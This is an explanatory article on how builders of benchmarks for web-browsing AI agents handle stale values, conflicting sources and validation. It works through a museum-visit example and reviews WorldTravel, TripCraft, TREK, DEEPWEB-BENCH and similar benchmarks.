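# Building benchmarks for web-browsing AI agents from live websites: conflicting sources, stale data and validation

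## What a live-web benchmark is and how its answers can be wrong

A web agent is an AI system that searches, opens and operates web pages to carry out a request. A benchmark for web agents is a set of such requests and a method for deciding whether an agent has fulfilled each one. In a live benchmark, agents work on real websites as they are on the day of the test. Researchers use the success rates to compare agents and track progress, but the rates mean little if the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. It is hard to guarantee correct answers about opening hours, prices and available booking slots, because these differ between websites and change from month to month.

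*GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes web agents from chatbots by their direct interaction with websites. A web agent clicks buttons, fills in forms and submits data, while a chatbot or search assistant mostly retrieves and summarises text. Consumers already have such agents. In October 2026 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's add-on for the Chrome browser so that it can read a user's open tabs and fill in forms. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own demonstration, the add-on went through sofa listings in several tabs and compiled the best options.

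*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent with a typical working cycle. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot of the current page with numbered labels on the buttons, links and text boxes. A language model writes a short thought and picks an action: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, or answer. The browser carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. The cycle ends when the model answers or, in the paper's experiments, after 15 steps. Asked for the price of a two-year protection plan for a PS4 on Amazon, the agent found the console, then the plan, and answered $30.99. That price came from a live page, and Amazon can change it at any time.

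### The parts of a task

A task has a request, written in plain language, and an environment, which is the set of pages on which the agent works. It also needs a standard of correctness, which can be a gold answer (the answer or outcome that the benchmark treats as correct) or a list of success criteria that any acceptable result has to meet. A scoring rule compares the agent's work with that standard.

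*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defined three scoring rules for written answers. Exact match gives a score of one only if the agent's answer is identical to the gold answer, while "must include" gives a score of one if the agent's answer contains it. Fuzzy match uses a language model to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, so "2h58min" and "2:58" count as equal. For requests that change something, such as placing an order, a program checks the website's database or pages for the change. Many later benchmarks leave the whole decision on whether an agent's work meets the success criteria to a language model, called an LLM judge.

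A gold answer suits a question with one settled answer, but many everyday requests don't have one. He et al. could label only 22.3% of their answers "golden", meaning a complete list of acceptable responses that would stay stable in the short term. They labelled the rest "possible" because the request was open-ended, there were too many acceptable answers to list, or the answer depended on real-time information such as flight prices.

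*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses success criteria instead of gold answers, with an average of 7.6 criteria per request. One example is a request for a bag under $75 that suits full-day backpacking. Many bags qualify, but if a shop raises a bag's price from $70 to $80, a good recommendation becomes a bad one even though the request and criteria haven't changed. The price is what *WorldTravel* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, calls a constraint parameter, meaning a fact from a source that limits which answers are acceptable. Closing times and free booking slots are other examples. With success criteria, the builder doesn't have to store an answer, but a person or program still has to check the bag's price. The page may also change between the agent's visit and the judge's, which *CAP* (2026), a live benchmark of 420 tasks, lists among its limitations.

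### Live sites, snapshots and replicas

The argument for using real websites is that they make tests more realistic. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test should come as close as possible to how people actually use agents, with realistic tasks on a wide range of real sites. Real sites also have date pickers, endless scrolling, pop-ups and embedded frames, which *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) finds are missing or under-represented in simulated sites.

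WebVoyager, which He and colleagues published along with their agent, is the standard early example of a live benchmark. It has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Its results are hard to repeat because two teams that run the same task a month apart, or from different countries, may see different pages. Some sites also block agents. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the live benchmark of Xue and colleagues, and that changes to websites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. A failure on a live site is also hard to interpret because, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, the cause may be the agent's own weakness, or a site that blocked it or left out the information it needed.

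A snapshot is a saved copy of pages or data as they stood on one date. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used this method to collect 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Paid workers demonstrated each task in a browser while a tool saved the pages, their layout and the network traffic. Researchers can then replay the task by rerunning the recorded actions or serving the recorded responses. Every agent gets the same pages for as long as the files exist, but it can reach only the pages a worker visited. Mind2Web also scores each step against the recorded click or keystroke, so an agent that takes a different valid route loses points.

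WebArena consists of replica websites whose content the benchmark's makers control. Zhou and colleagues set up a working online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store management system, added tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia, and wrote 812 tasks. Agents can explore and change the sites freely, and a script then resets them to the same starting state. The team avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and unpredictable content changes prevent fair comparison over time.

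Replicas cover few sites, and good ones take work to build. In a pilot for WebHarbor, which has AI coding agents build the replicas, 13 of 26 sites had visual defects such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions. Replicas also need upkeep. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks in a revised WebArena because the Wikipedia copy they needed could no longer be downloaded. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) built each of its replicas in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. The tasks and data are the same in every version, so the benchmark tests how agents cope with changing layouts but not with changing facts.

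### A museum visit with four faults

In an invented example, a builder wants to add this request to a benchmark: "What is the latest time on a Thursday that two adults can join the queue and still have the recommended visit before the museum closes, and what will the tickets cost?" Three kinds of source are relevant to the answer.

| Source | Closing time | Adult ticket | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|
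| Museum's official page | 18:00 (last admission 17:15) | €14 | 2 hours |
| Recent visitor reviews | not given | not given | 2½ hours, including half an hour in the queue |
| Blog posts from three years ago | 17:00 | €11 | not given |

Suppose the official page is up to date and the reviewers are right about the queue. Visitors who queue for half an hour and spend two hours in the galleries must arrive by 15:30 to finish by 18:00. Two tickets cost €28. The builder can still end up with a wrong gold answer in at least four ways.

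**Misreading a page.** The builder, or the program that extracts the facts, mistakes the last admission time, 17:15, for the closing time, so the gold answer becomes 14:45. The benchmark then fails an agent that correctly answers 15:30 and passes one that makes the same mistake. The source is correct, so a careful second reading fixes the error. The second reader should preferably not be the same model as the first, which may well repeat the mistake.

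A **source conflict** occurs when two sources give incompatible values for the same fact at the same time. Today the official page lists 18:00 and a blog post lists 17:00, so even a careful reader finds two answers. The builder has to choose one, perhaps with a precedence rule, which ranks sources in a fixed order. If the builder trusts the blog and stores 14:30 and €22, an agent that used the official page fails, while one that stopped at the first blog post passes.

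Success criteria do not always prevent this. An LLM judge that checks only whether the cited page supports the agent's claim will accept 17:00, because the blog post contains it. Huang and colleagues guard against this in a task about renting a studio by requiring each rent to appear on the property's own listing page.

A **stale value** was correct when the builder recorded it but no longer is. Suppose the builder stores 15:30 and €28 in March, and in October the museum starts closing at 17:30 and charging €16. The right answer is now 15:00 and €32, but the benchmark fails an agent that finds it and passes one that repeats the March answer from memory. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that once fixed answers to financial questions leak into training data, a benchmark rewards recall over search. A stored value can go stale even when no sources disagree, since by October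 every page on the web might show the new hours. Drift is this kind of change in the value a live source returns while the source still works.

Dates and times cause similar problems. One WebVoyager task was to find a hotel in Bali for January 1 to 4, 2024. Nobody can complete it now because those dates have passed, so it is an expired task. A task also expires when a change to the site makes it impossible. Another task was to find locksmiths "open now", and its correct answer depends on the hour and the time zone. A question's time anchor is the words or code that specify which moment it is about. Akkil and colleagues replaced "now" with "at 10.00AM" and had a program fill in hotel dates about three weeks ahead.

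Two sources can appear to conflict when they describe different quantities. A museum's official page gives two hours for a visit and reviewers give two and a half, but the museum counts only time in the galleries, while the reviewers count from when they joined the queue. A builder who treats this as a conflict and prefers the official page ignores the queue and stores 16:00 as the latest arrival time. The benchmark then fails an agent that read both sources and answered 15:30, and passes one that never read a review. The precedence rule causes the error here, although the same rule would have given the right closing time.

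In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in search results. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the excerpts on the results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. The researchers call such answers complementary information and distinguish them from conflicts due to outdated information or misinformation. In conflicts due to outdated information, the sources disagree because at least one is stale. The blog's 17:00 may have been right three years ago or wrong from the start. We can't tell which from the times 18:00 and 17:00 alone, or whether the museum's own page is the one that is out of date.

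*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of validity that these errors violate. A benchmark has outcome validity if a positive result truly indicates success, so a wrong gold answer violates it. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task when, and only when, the agent has the ability being tested. An expired task fails that condition because even an agent with the ability can't solve it.

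The scoring rule can also make a score wrong when the gold answer is right. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the checker rejected a task the agent had done, and in 4.7% the task was broken, a category that includes stale reference answers. They sampled only runs marked as failures, so their figures do not cover failed runs marked as successes. Those errors occur too, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that faulty text matching makes WebArena overstate agents' performance by 5.2%.

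Zhu and colleagues also advise builders to freeze the environment at release and not to rely on websites that keep changing. In the museum example, this would fix only one of the four errors. An answer that was correct in March stays correct in a March snapshot, as long as the question is about the saved pages, but the misread 17:15, the blog's 17:00 and the discarded queue would remain wrong. In a replica, builders could edit the blog post so that every page agreed, but the benchmark would then not test whether an agent can handle conflicting sources, which it will encounter in real use.

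Evidence on how often each fault occurs comes from benchmark builders' accounts of their methods, field studies of disagreement between web sources, and audits and repair records of published benchmarks. Researchers also take repeated measurements to track how fast answers go out of date, and run controlled experiments in which they vary the pages or the scoring and measure the effect on agents' results. Theoretical work addresses how to weigh sources and when to recheck them.

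## How builders extract hours, prices and availability

*WorldTravel*, the travel-planning benchmark paper that supplied the term "constraint parameter", gives one of the fullest accounts of how builders get a closing time or a ticket price from a website into a gold answer. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, published it with Humanlaya Data in February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. The benchmark has 150 travel requests, 30 each for Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. For each request, an agent has to fit visits, meals and journeys into a timetable that a traveller could follow. Agents work on replica pages that the team wrote from real data.

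### Collecting the facts

*WorldTravel* used human annotators to collect "factual data" from venues' official sites and from booking platforms. This data includes a restaurant's break between lunch and dinner, for example from 15:00 to 18:00, and a museum's weekly closing day. A venue rarely has a single price, so the annotators recorded separate prices for adults, children, students, seniors and EU citizens, the difference between standard and skip-the-line tickets, and extras such as audio guides. For venues that require reservations, they also recorded the entry times and whether each was still available.

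Official sites leave out much of the information needed to plan a schedule, so the annotators took "practical data" from review platforms such as TripAdvisor, travel blogs and visitors' posts. This data includes how long a visit or meal lasts, how early to arrive, and where a river cruise boards. In the team's example, a museum's official hours are 09:00 to 18:00, and reviewers repeatedly mention 30-minute security queues in high season. The annotators record the hours as an opening period and the queue as a 30-minute arrival buffer.

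A second reader can check a museum's 18:00 closing time on its web page, but can't check visit lengths the same way, such as *WorldTravel*'s example figures of 90 minutes for a quick tour and 180 for a thorough one. Reviewers differ, and an annotator has to turn their comments into one number or a narrow range. *WorldTravel* gives no rule for doing this, such as how many reviews to read or whether to average them. In its two published sample tasks, all four attractions with an arrival buffer have the same one, 15 minutes, which looks more like a convention than four separate findings.

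### From facts to pass-or-fail rules

The team then turned the facts into constraints that a program can check. In the formulas below, a visit starts at time s and finishes at time f, and the next activity starts at s′.

| Rule | Formula | Where the parameter comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The visit starts at a bookable time | s ∈ R, where R is the set of free slots | Booking pages |
| The visit falls within opening hours | [s, f] ⊆ W, where W is the opening period | Official sites |
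| The visit lasts long enough | f − s ≥ p, where p is the minimum length | Reviews and guides |
| The traveller reaches the next activity in time | s′ ≥ f + τ + δ, where τ is the travel time and δ the arrival buffer | Travel-time tables for τ, reviews and blogs for δ |

These are hard constraints, and an itinerary that breaks any of them counts as infeasible. Soft constraints cover costs and the choice of hotel, and they count only if the itinerary is feasible. To pass the cost check, the agent's total for a venue must exactly equal the expected total, so the agent has to use, for example, one €18 family ticket instead of three individual tickets.

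One published task leaves little spare time between visits. A family of four wants to see three sights in Berlin on August 5. In the gold answer, they enter the DDR Museum at 10:00, the Berlin Story Bunker at 14:00 and the cathedral at 18:30. The museum visit takes at least 120 minutes, so they leave at 12:00 at the earliest. They have to be at the bunker by 13:45, and lunch takes at least an hour, which leaves at most 45 minutes for two journeys. The bunker visit takes at least 240 minutes, so they leave at 18:00 at the earliest and have at most 15 minutes to reach the cathedral, where the buffer requires them to arrive by 18:15.

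In such a schedule, an estimate can determine whether a task has a solution. If the annotators had given the cathedral the 30-minute buffer from their own museum example, the task would have been impossible because the family would have had no time for the journey, even with the same information on the official sites. A wrong estimate from visitor reviews can therefore be as harmful as a misread closing time, and a second reader will find it harder to catch.

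The scoring programs are simpler than the formulas. The three that check times compare the length of a visit with the minimum, the entry time with a target range, and the arrival time with the start time minus the buffer. None compares the end of a visit with the closing time. A closing time affects the score only through the slot that the builder chose as correct. The instructions to agents allow a visit to run past closing if the booking page offers the slot and the request does not forbid it.

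### Writing the pages and removing other answers

The *WorldTravel* team had a language model write web pages from the collected data, then reviewed the pages by hand. A diagram lists GPT-5.2 as the writer, although an appendix describes the pages as "handcrafted". The team spread the facts about each venue over several pages, as on the real web. One page lists the attractions, a booking page shows prices and free slots, and a guide in the style of a travel blog mentions how long to stay. Agents request these pages through functions. One version of the test returns screenshots, in which a greyed-out button means a slot is taken, and the other returns the same information as text.

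The benchmark has 2,003 pages but far fewer independent facts. It covers 87 venues whose hours and prices somebody had to look up: 36 attractions, 25 restaurants and 26 hotels. Each of the 61 attractions and restaurants has a separate booking page for every day of August, which accounts for 1,891 pages, or about 94% of the total.

One sample prompt asks a model to write a booking page for a walking tour in Paris, a city that is not in the final benchmark. The builders set the adult price at €68, the child price at €10 and the opening hours at 09:45 to 17:30. They left the entry times to the model, asking only for a variety of slots and suggesting 9:15, 9:30 and 9:45 as examples. Two of these are before the opening time, so a model that followed the prompt closely would have produced a page that contradicts itself. Builders who write their own pages can therefore introduce conflicts in addition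 to any they copy from sources.

The slot availability could hardly have come from observation. The published booking page for St. Stephen's Cathedral in Vienna shows August 2026, but the paper is dated February 10 of that year, when nobody could have known which entry times would sell out in August.

The team also changed the pages on purpose so that each tightly constrained task had only one solution. They first worked out a valid itinerary, then blocked slots, reduced the number of remaining tickets and changed visit lengths until the alternatives no longer worked. In the Berlin example, they could grey out the bunker's morning slots to stop the family from starting there. Such a change could break an older task that relied on the same slot, so the team gave each batch of tasks its own range of dates.

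Builders who take questions from a live site usually read the page and derive the answer, while WorldTravel started from an answer and fitted the page to it. Its gold answer is grounded in real museums, price lists and opening hours but no longer describes any of them on a particular day. A visitor to the real cathedral on August 5 may find no 18:30 entry, or a dozen other free slots. The gold answer would therefore be useless for scoring an agent given the same request and an ordinary browser.

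This has advantages for scoring inside the replica. The answer cannot go stale, because the page never changes, and an agent cannot recall an invented slot from an older copy of the museum's site. Annotators' misreadings also affect scores much less. If an annotator mistook the last admission time for the closing time, the replica page would show the same wrong time, and an answer based on it would still be scored correctly, although the replica would be less like the real museum.

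The scores depend on each task having only one solution. The published tasks list particular entry times as hard constraints, so an agent that found a different timetable without conflicts would still fail. A program could check whether another timetable works by trying every combination of free slots for the requested venues, which is a small search for a one-day trip. *WorldTravel* reports no such search and claims only that the changes "often" reduce the valid itineraries to one.

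### How the team checked its tasks

Each task went through three rounds of review. Its author checked the request and the solution, a second annotator solved the task independently and compared results, and an external reviewer then judged whether the request was clear and the answer correct. The team kept only tasks that passed all three rounds. It also ran pilot tests with GPT-4.1, Doubao-1.8-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro to remove edge cases, aiming to leave no task trivial or unsolvable.

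Independent solving is the most informative of these checks, because the second annotator can find an ambiguous request, a missing page or a second valid timetable. It cannot show that the replica matches the museum's real site, since the annotator solves the task from the same pages as the agents. *WorldTravel* describes an earlier check of the collected data, but that check compares official and practical sources with each other. The paper does not report how often the second annotator disagreed with the first, how many tasks failed a round, or how many values were corrected.

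Errors could also spread from one task to others. The builders first wrote core scenarios, then derived several tasks from each by changing the travellers' ages, languages, budgets or ticket types. If a core scenario has a wrong visit length, its derived tasks probably share it. Errors in the 150 tasks are therefore not independent, and a reviewer who accepts a mistake in one task may well accept it in another.

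The team used pilot runs of Doubao-1.8-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro to help decide which tasks to keep, and both models also appear in the final results, scoring 8.67% and 8.00% in the text version. This could distort their scores relative to models not used in the selection. Their scores would be too low if the team dropped tasks they solved easily, and too high if it dropped tasks they failed for odd reasons. The published criteria are too vague to tell which happened.

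### What the scores say about the facts

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first in the original tests. It produced a feasible itinerary for 49 of the 150 tasks (32.67%) with text and 29 (19.33%) with screenshots. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.33% with text and 14.00% with screenshots. GPT-5.1 fell from 16.67% with text to 2.67% with screenshots.

The gap between models' results with text and with screenshots roughly measures agents' extraction error, because the facts and the scoring stay the same. Averaged over seven models, the share of tasks in which the model met the constraints on entry times fell from 27% with text to 16% with screenshots, and the share for minimum visit lengths fell from 42% to 30%. Builders who use a model to extract slots from real booking pages face the same greyed-out buttons and crowded layouts, so they have the same reason to check its output.

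*WorldTravel* also tested models on the 30 tasks it judged most tightly constrained, giving them all the hard-constraint parameters in structured form so that they only had to plan. GPT-5.2 stayed at 36.67%, GPT-5.1 rose from 13.33% to 16.67%, and Doubao-1.8-Pro fell from 13.33% to 3.33%. *WorldTravel* concludes that planning is hard even with perfect information. The result is also weak evidence that the pages matched the builders' own parameters, because models given those parameters directly should have done much better if the two had conflicted in many tasks. But a model that cannot plan would fail either way, and each task is worth 3.33 points, so the test could reveal only widespread errors. The choice of tasks is also puzzling, because GPT-5.2 did slightly better on these 30 than on the full set, yet succeeded on only 13.5% of tasks with 10 or 11 hard constraints.

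ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the middle of the year, reports newer scores. The company's own Seed2.0 Pro scored 23.3% with text and 12.0% with screenshots, and the cheaper Seed2.0 Lite scored 24.0% and 14.0%. GPT-5.2 was still first, with the same figures as in February. Lite led Pro by only one task in the text version, so a few faulty tasks could change the order of models with similar scores. None of these scores covers the models of late 2026, so they don't show what current agents can do.

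### Why people failed too

Five people with graduate-level education tried a sample of 30 tasks, and 77.86% of their itineraries were scored as feasible. The rest may have failed because the tasks are hard for people, because some of the gold answers are wrong, or because the scoring rejects itineraries that would have worked.

Difficulty is a plausible explanation. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), human experts need 1.5 hours on average for a WorldTravel task. They read many pages and track entry times, queues, menus and fares, and one mistake is enough to fail the task.

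Faulty tasks are plausible too, because small error rates add up across a task's constraints. Suppose a task has ten hard constraints, which is close to the average, and 2.5% of the recorded values are wrong, independently of each other. The chance that all ten are right is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. An error in one value out of forty could therefore account for every human failure. Knowing the extraction error rate would help test this explanation, because at 0.1%, faulty values would spoil only about 1% of the tasks.

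According to the published averages, participants broke 6.48% of the hard constraints across all their itineraries. Feasible itineraries break none, so all the violations come from the 22% that failed, which broke about 29% of their hard constraints on average. A single wrong value in the gold answer would usually produce one violation. Several violations in one itinerary fit better with a participant who chose a bad morning slot and disrupted the rest of the day. But they also fit a participant who found a valid timetable in a different order, since swapping two museums misses two of the expected entry times.

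Results for individual tasks would help to show whether the tasks are faulty or just difficult, but *WorldTravel* reports only averages. If everyone failed the same tasks, those tasks would be suspect, whereas difficulty would be the better explanation for scattered failures. Someone could also check each failed itinerary against the pages by hand, as Dong and colleagues did with failed runs on other benchmarks. With 30 tasks, the human figure is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction.

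Faulty tasks alone cannot explain the models' low scores. Even if every human failure came from a faulty task, about 78% of the tasks would be sound, and GPT-5.2 solved fewer than half that number. Faults also cannot explain why the models' average success rate falls from 36.3% on tasks with six or seven hard constraints to 3.4% on tasks with ten or eleven. At an error rate of 2.5% per value, the share of faulty tasks would rise only from about 16% to 24% over the same range.

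### Scraped, estimated and borrowed values

WorldTravel's annotators could look up every venue because there were only 87. Larger benchmarks need programs to collect the data, and programs leave gaps. Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues (2025) built *TripCraft*, a set of 1,000 trip requests for 140 US cities, from scraped websites and open data to replace the partly synthetic data of earlier work. Their main example of such data is TravelPlanner, an older benchmark that lists accommodation from New York under 312 cities. A listed price may be accurate for the hotel, but the hotel is not in the city where the agent has to book it.

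Several kinds of value in Chaudhuri and colleagues' data are not observations, although they describe the data as coming entirely from real sources. They removed incomplete scraped entries or filled the gaps with default values. They estimated prices by combining the dollar signs review sites use to show how expensive a place is with an index of city price levels. Two dollar signs stand for a range of prices, so a total calculated from them can look exact even though the underlying figure is a guess. Such estimates might be adequate for ranking restaurants by cost, but they would be a poor basis for an exact cost check like WorldTravel's.

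TripCraft took its flight table from TravelPlanner because the table was too large to collect again, and shifted the dates to match its newer list of concerts and sports events. Flights make up 3.4 million of the roughly 3.5 million entries in the database. Each record describes a real flight, but on a different date from the one the benchmark now gives. Since schedules and fares vary with the season and the day of the week, the flight may not have run on the new date, or may have cost a different amount.

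Visit lengths in TripCraft come from the type of attraction. Every museum starts at 3 hours, every landmark at 3 hours and every park or nature site at 4.5 hours. The scoring formula then adjusts the figure for the traveller's style and the number of attractions that day:

- For an adventurous traveller, expected length = category length − k(n − n_min).
- For a laid-back traveller, expected length = category length + k(n_max − n).

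Here n is the number of attractions in the day, and k is the change in visit length per attraction. For three-day trips, k is 0.28 hours, n_min is 0 and n_max is 5. On a day with two attractions, the adventurous traveller should spend 2.44 hours in a museum and the laid-back one 3.84. The builders calculated k and the limits from itineraries that 25 graduate students wrote for the benchmark. The adjustments are therefore based on students' plans for imaginary trips rather than on timed visits.

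TripCraft's scoring penalizes errors in such estimates less than WorldTravel's does. It multiplies a visit-length score by an attraction-count score, and the length score falls gradually as a visit departs from the expected time. A two-hour museum visit gets a length score of about 0.92 out of 1 under the adventurous profile and 0.25 under the laid-back one. If the category figure is off by half an hour, most scores shift a little. In WorldTravel, a 119-minute visit fails the whole itinerary if the recorded minimum is 120. Rough data is therefore better suited to gradual scoring than to pass-or-fail scoring, which needs closely checked parameters.

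*TripTailor* is larger, with more than 500,000 real points of interest and nearly 4,000 itineraries. Its builders also object to the simulated data of earlier benchmarks. The checks that a team can make on 87 venues aren't feasible for a collection this large. At one minute per place, reading each entry once would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A team could still check a random sample and publish the share of wrong values.

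*ChinaTravel* collected real, open-ended travel requests from 1,154 people, because requests that builders assemble from a fixed menu of constraints miss much of what travellers ask for. The benchmark translates these requests into a formal language so that a program can test whether a plan is feasible and meets the stated demands. This translation is another step that can introduce errors. If a traveller asks for a hotel "near" the station and the formal version sets a limit of one kilometre, that limit comes from the builder's interpretation rather than from any website.

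### Recorded answers and invented worlds

Builders can store a real service's responses instead of copying values into a table. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark with ten travel tools whose real responses the builders stored, so that every agent receives the same reply to the same call. This removes one chance of error, because no annotator has to read a price off a page and type it in. The stored responses are still only as accurate as the service was on the day of the recording, and they cover only what somebody recorded.

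Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented nearly all the data in *TREK*. Only the airports and the cities they serve come from a public reference list. A program generated 212,530 records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, including their schedules, prices, amenities and ratings. The researchers argue that a benchmark can certify a plan as workable only if its facts are stable and consistent with each other, which data scraped from a changing web cannot guarantee. They also wanted to avoid the copyright and privacy problems of republishing real listings. They describe the data as controlled, without claiming it is real, and consider control the stronger property for certification.

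Builders who control a site's data can run two checks that real sites do not allow. Qi and colleagues ran a reference solution for each of their 800 tasks through the same program used to score the agents, and every one got full marks. This shows that each task has at least one acceptable answer, though not that the program accepts every good one. They also included 267 impossible requests, which they could prove impossible because the database contains every flight and hotel in the benchmark's world. On a live site, a failed search does not prove that a flight doesn't exist, because the agent or the builder may have looked in the wrong place.

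Builders can still make mistakes when they invent data. The TREK team first listed 19 pairs of traveller types that it considered incompatible. An audit of the data found thousands of places that suited both types in each pair, and the team noticed that several pairs relied on stereotypes about age or disability. It dropped the list and kept only logical contradictions. Checking prices or opening hours against a source would never have found this mistake, because it was in a rule about the data rather than in a record.

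The best model on TREK, GPT-5.6, produced a fully acceptable plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks in July 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 32.67% on WorldTravel, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, data and scoring, so the difference between the scores does not measure progress between the models.

The main types of value in the four benchmarks with the clearest accounts are as follows. "Observed" means a person or program took the value from a real source, even if it has changed since.

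| Benchmark | Observed | Estimated | Invented or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldTravel* | Opening hours, fares, hotel details | Visit lengths, arrival buffers | Sold-out slots, remaining tickets, some visit lengths |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Scraped restaurants, attractions and events; transit stops | Prices from dollar signs, visit lengths by category | Defaults for missing entries, new dates on old flights |
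| *Beyond Itinerary Planning* | Recorded replies from travel tools | Whatever the services themselves estimate | None described |
| Qi and colleagues | Airports and the cities they serve | None described | Schedules, prices, amenities, ratings |

Builders are more likely to alter availability than hours or prices. A museum's hours may hold for a season and its prices for a year, but a free slot can disappear within minutes. A builder who needs a fixed answer has to record availability at one moment or invent it. Benchmarks described as real-world therefore tend to be less realistic about whether a traveller could book than about names, places and opening hours.

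These accounts all come from builders describing their own work, so they are good evidence of what the builders intended and did, but weak evidence of how well it worked. Builders have little reason to advertise mistakes, and they rarely publish an extraction error rate, the share of recorded values that differ from the source. A second person could measure this quickly by looking up 200 randomly chosen values on saved copies of the original pages, without seeing the first person's entries. Five confirmed errors would mean a rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, more than a fifth of tasks with ten pass-or-fail constraints would contain at least one error.

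## How builders settle disagreements between sources

A builder who has copied every page correctly may still have two values for one fact. In the museum example, the official page gave the closing time as 18:00 and an old blog post gave it as 17:00. Builders' papers describe six rules for such cases, and most benchmarks combine several.

| Rule | Applied to the museum |
|---|---|
| Record both values as different quantities | Store two hours in the galleries and half an hour in the queue |
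| Rank the sources | Take 18:00 because the official page outranks the blog |
| Accept a range | Count any total from €22 to €28 for two tickets as correct |
| Name the source in the question | Ask for the closing time "according to the museum's official page" |
| Drop the item | Delete the request |
| Keep the conflict in the test | Expect the agent to notice both closing times and explain its choice |

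### Recording both values

*WorldTravel* records both a museum's official hours and its 30-minute queue. The paper presents this as a check that official sites and travellers' reports are consistent, but the two facts don't conflict, since a museum can open from 09:00 to 18:00 and still have a half-hour queue. Recording both facts keeps a builder from discarding a useful one that only looks like a rival value. This would have prevented the error in the museum example, where the builder kept the official two hours and ignored the queue.

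*WorldTravel* gives no rule for choosing between two different closing times. Its only example of this check is the queue, and its account of quality control doesn't cover conflicting hours either. The annotators took their factual data from booking platforms as well as the venues' own sites, and these can list different hours, so somebody must have chosen between them unless the sources agreed on all 87 venues.

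A builder who stores both values can also count the same minutes twice. The reviewers in the museum example reported two and a half hours, including half an hour in the queue. If the builder stores two and a half hours as the length of the visit and adds a 30-minute buffer, the latest arrival time becomes 15:00 instead of 15:30. To avoid this, the builder has to decide where each quantity starts and ends, for example by ending the queue and starting the visit at the ticket check.

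### Ranking the sources

*WorldTravel* gives its precedence rule in the instructions to agents. The traveller's request comes first, then the free slots on the booking page and the visit lengths in the guide, and business hours come last. If the booking page lists a slot at 16:00 and the guide recommends two hours, an agent may plan a visit from 16:00 to 18:00 even if the venue closes earlier. The same rule applies to restaurants, so a two-hour dinner may start at 21:00 and run past closing.

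This order gives every agent the same way to read the pages, but it gives the booking page too much weight. A free slot is good evidence that a visitor can enter at that time, but weak evidence that they can stay as long as the task requires. The replica page for St. Stephen's Cathedral in Vienna puts last entry one hour before closing, and one of the published tasks requires a visit of at least 90 minutes there. A visitor who used the last entry time would have to stay until at least half an hour after closing.

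In one experiment, the team used the opposite rule. It gave models all the hard-constraint parameters in structured form and told them to keep every visit within opening hours. This changed the rule for resolving conflicts as well as how models received the facts. If any gold timetable includes a visit that runs past closing, models could not have reproduced it without breaking their instructions. GPT-5.2's unchanged score of 36.67% is therefore less clear evidence about planning than it first appears.

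Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, rank documents by who published them. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks about industries such as electric cars and computer chips. In each task, an agent fills in a table of eight companies or products and eight questions, which makes 6,400 answers in all. The facts are mostly revenues, prices and profit margins, but the builders face the same problem as with opening hours. They give every source one of four levels:

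- T1 covers regulatory filings, final rules and other official disclosures.
- T2 covers statistical datasets and research firms that publish their methods.
- T3 covers established news media and analysts at investment banks.
- T4 covers blogs, forums and other sources that are hard to verify.

Xie and colleagues assign each source a level by hand from a fixed scheme, unlike statistical methods that estimate how accurate each source is. The gold answer relies on T1 or T2 sources whenever they exist. Of the supporting sources, 61% are T1, 24% are T2 and 15% are T3 or lower. Xie and colleagues want outsiders to check each score against the evidence, and the levels show what kind of document an answer depends on.

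The case for official sources is stronger for company accounts than for opening hours. A company can face legal penalties for misstating its revenue in a filing, while a museum that leaves last winter's hours on its website usually risks only annoying visitors. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their levels favour countries where companies must publish detailed accounts.

*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) gives official sources priority only if the task asks for them. It tests 16 models on 100 web-search tasks that have no gold answers. An LLM judge opens only the pages that the agent cited and decides whether they support each part of its answer. If the pages disagree, the judge considers them together and returns one of its usual verdicts: correct, incorrect or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" is for pages that the judge cannot open, so there is no verdict for unresolved conflicts.

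Liu and colleagues don't give an explicit reason for this policy. The closest they come is their principle that agents must see every condition in the task, including any on sources, so that scoring has no hidden requirements. By that principle, an agent shouldn't lose a point for trusting a travel blog if nobody told it to prefer official pages. Xie and colleagues follow the principle only partly, since their instructions ask agents for authoritative sources but do not reveal the four levels.

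Liu and colleagues' policy can unintentionally favor agents that cite less evidence. Suppose one agent cites only the old blog post for a 17:00 closing time, and the judge finds that the post supports the answer. If another agent gives the same answer but also cites the official page, the judge sees the conflict and may reject the answer.

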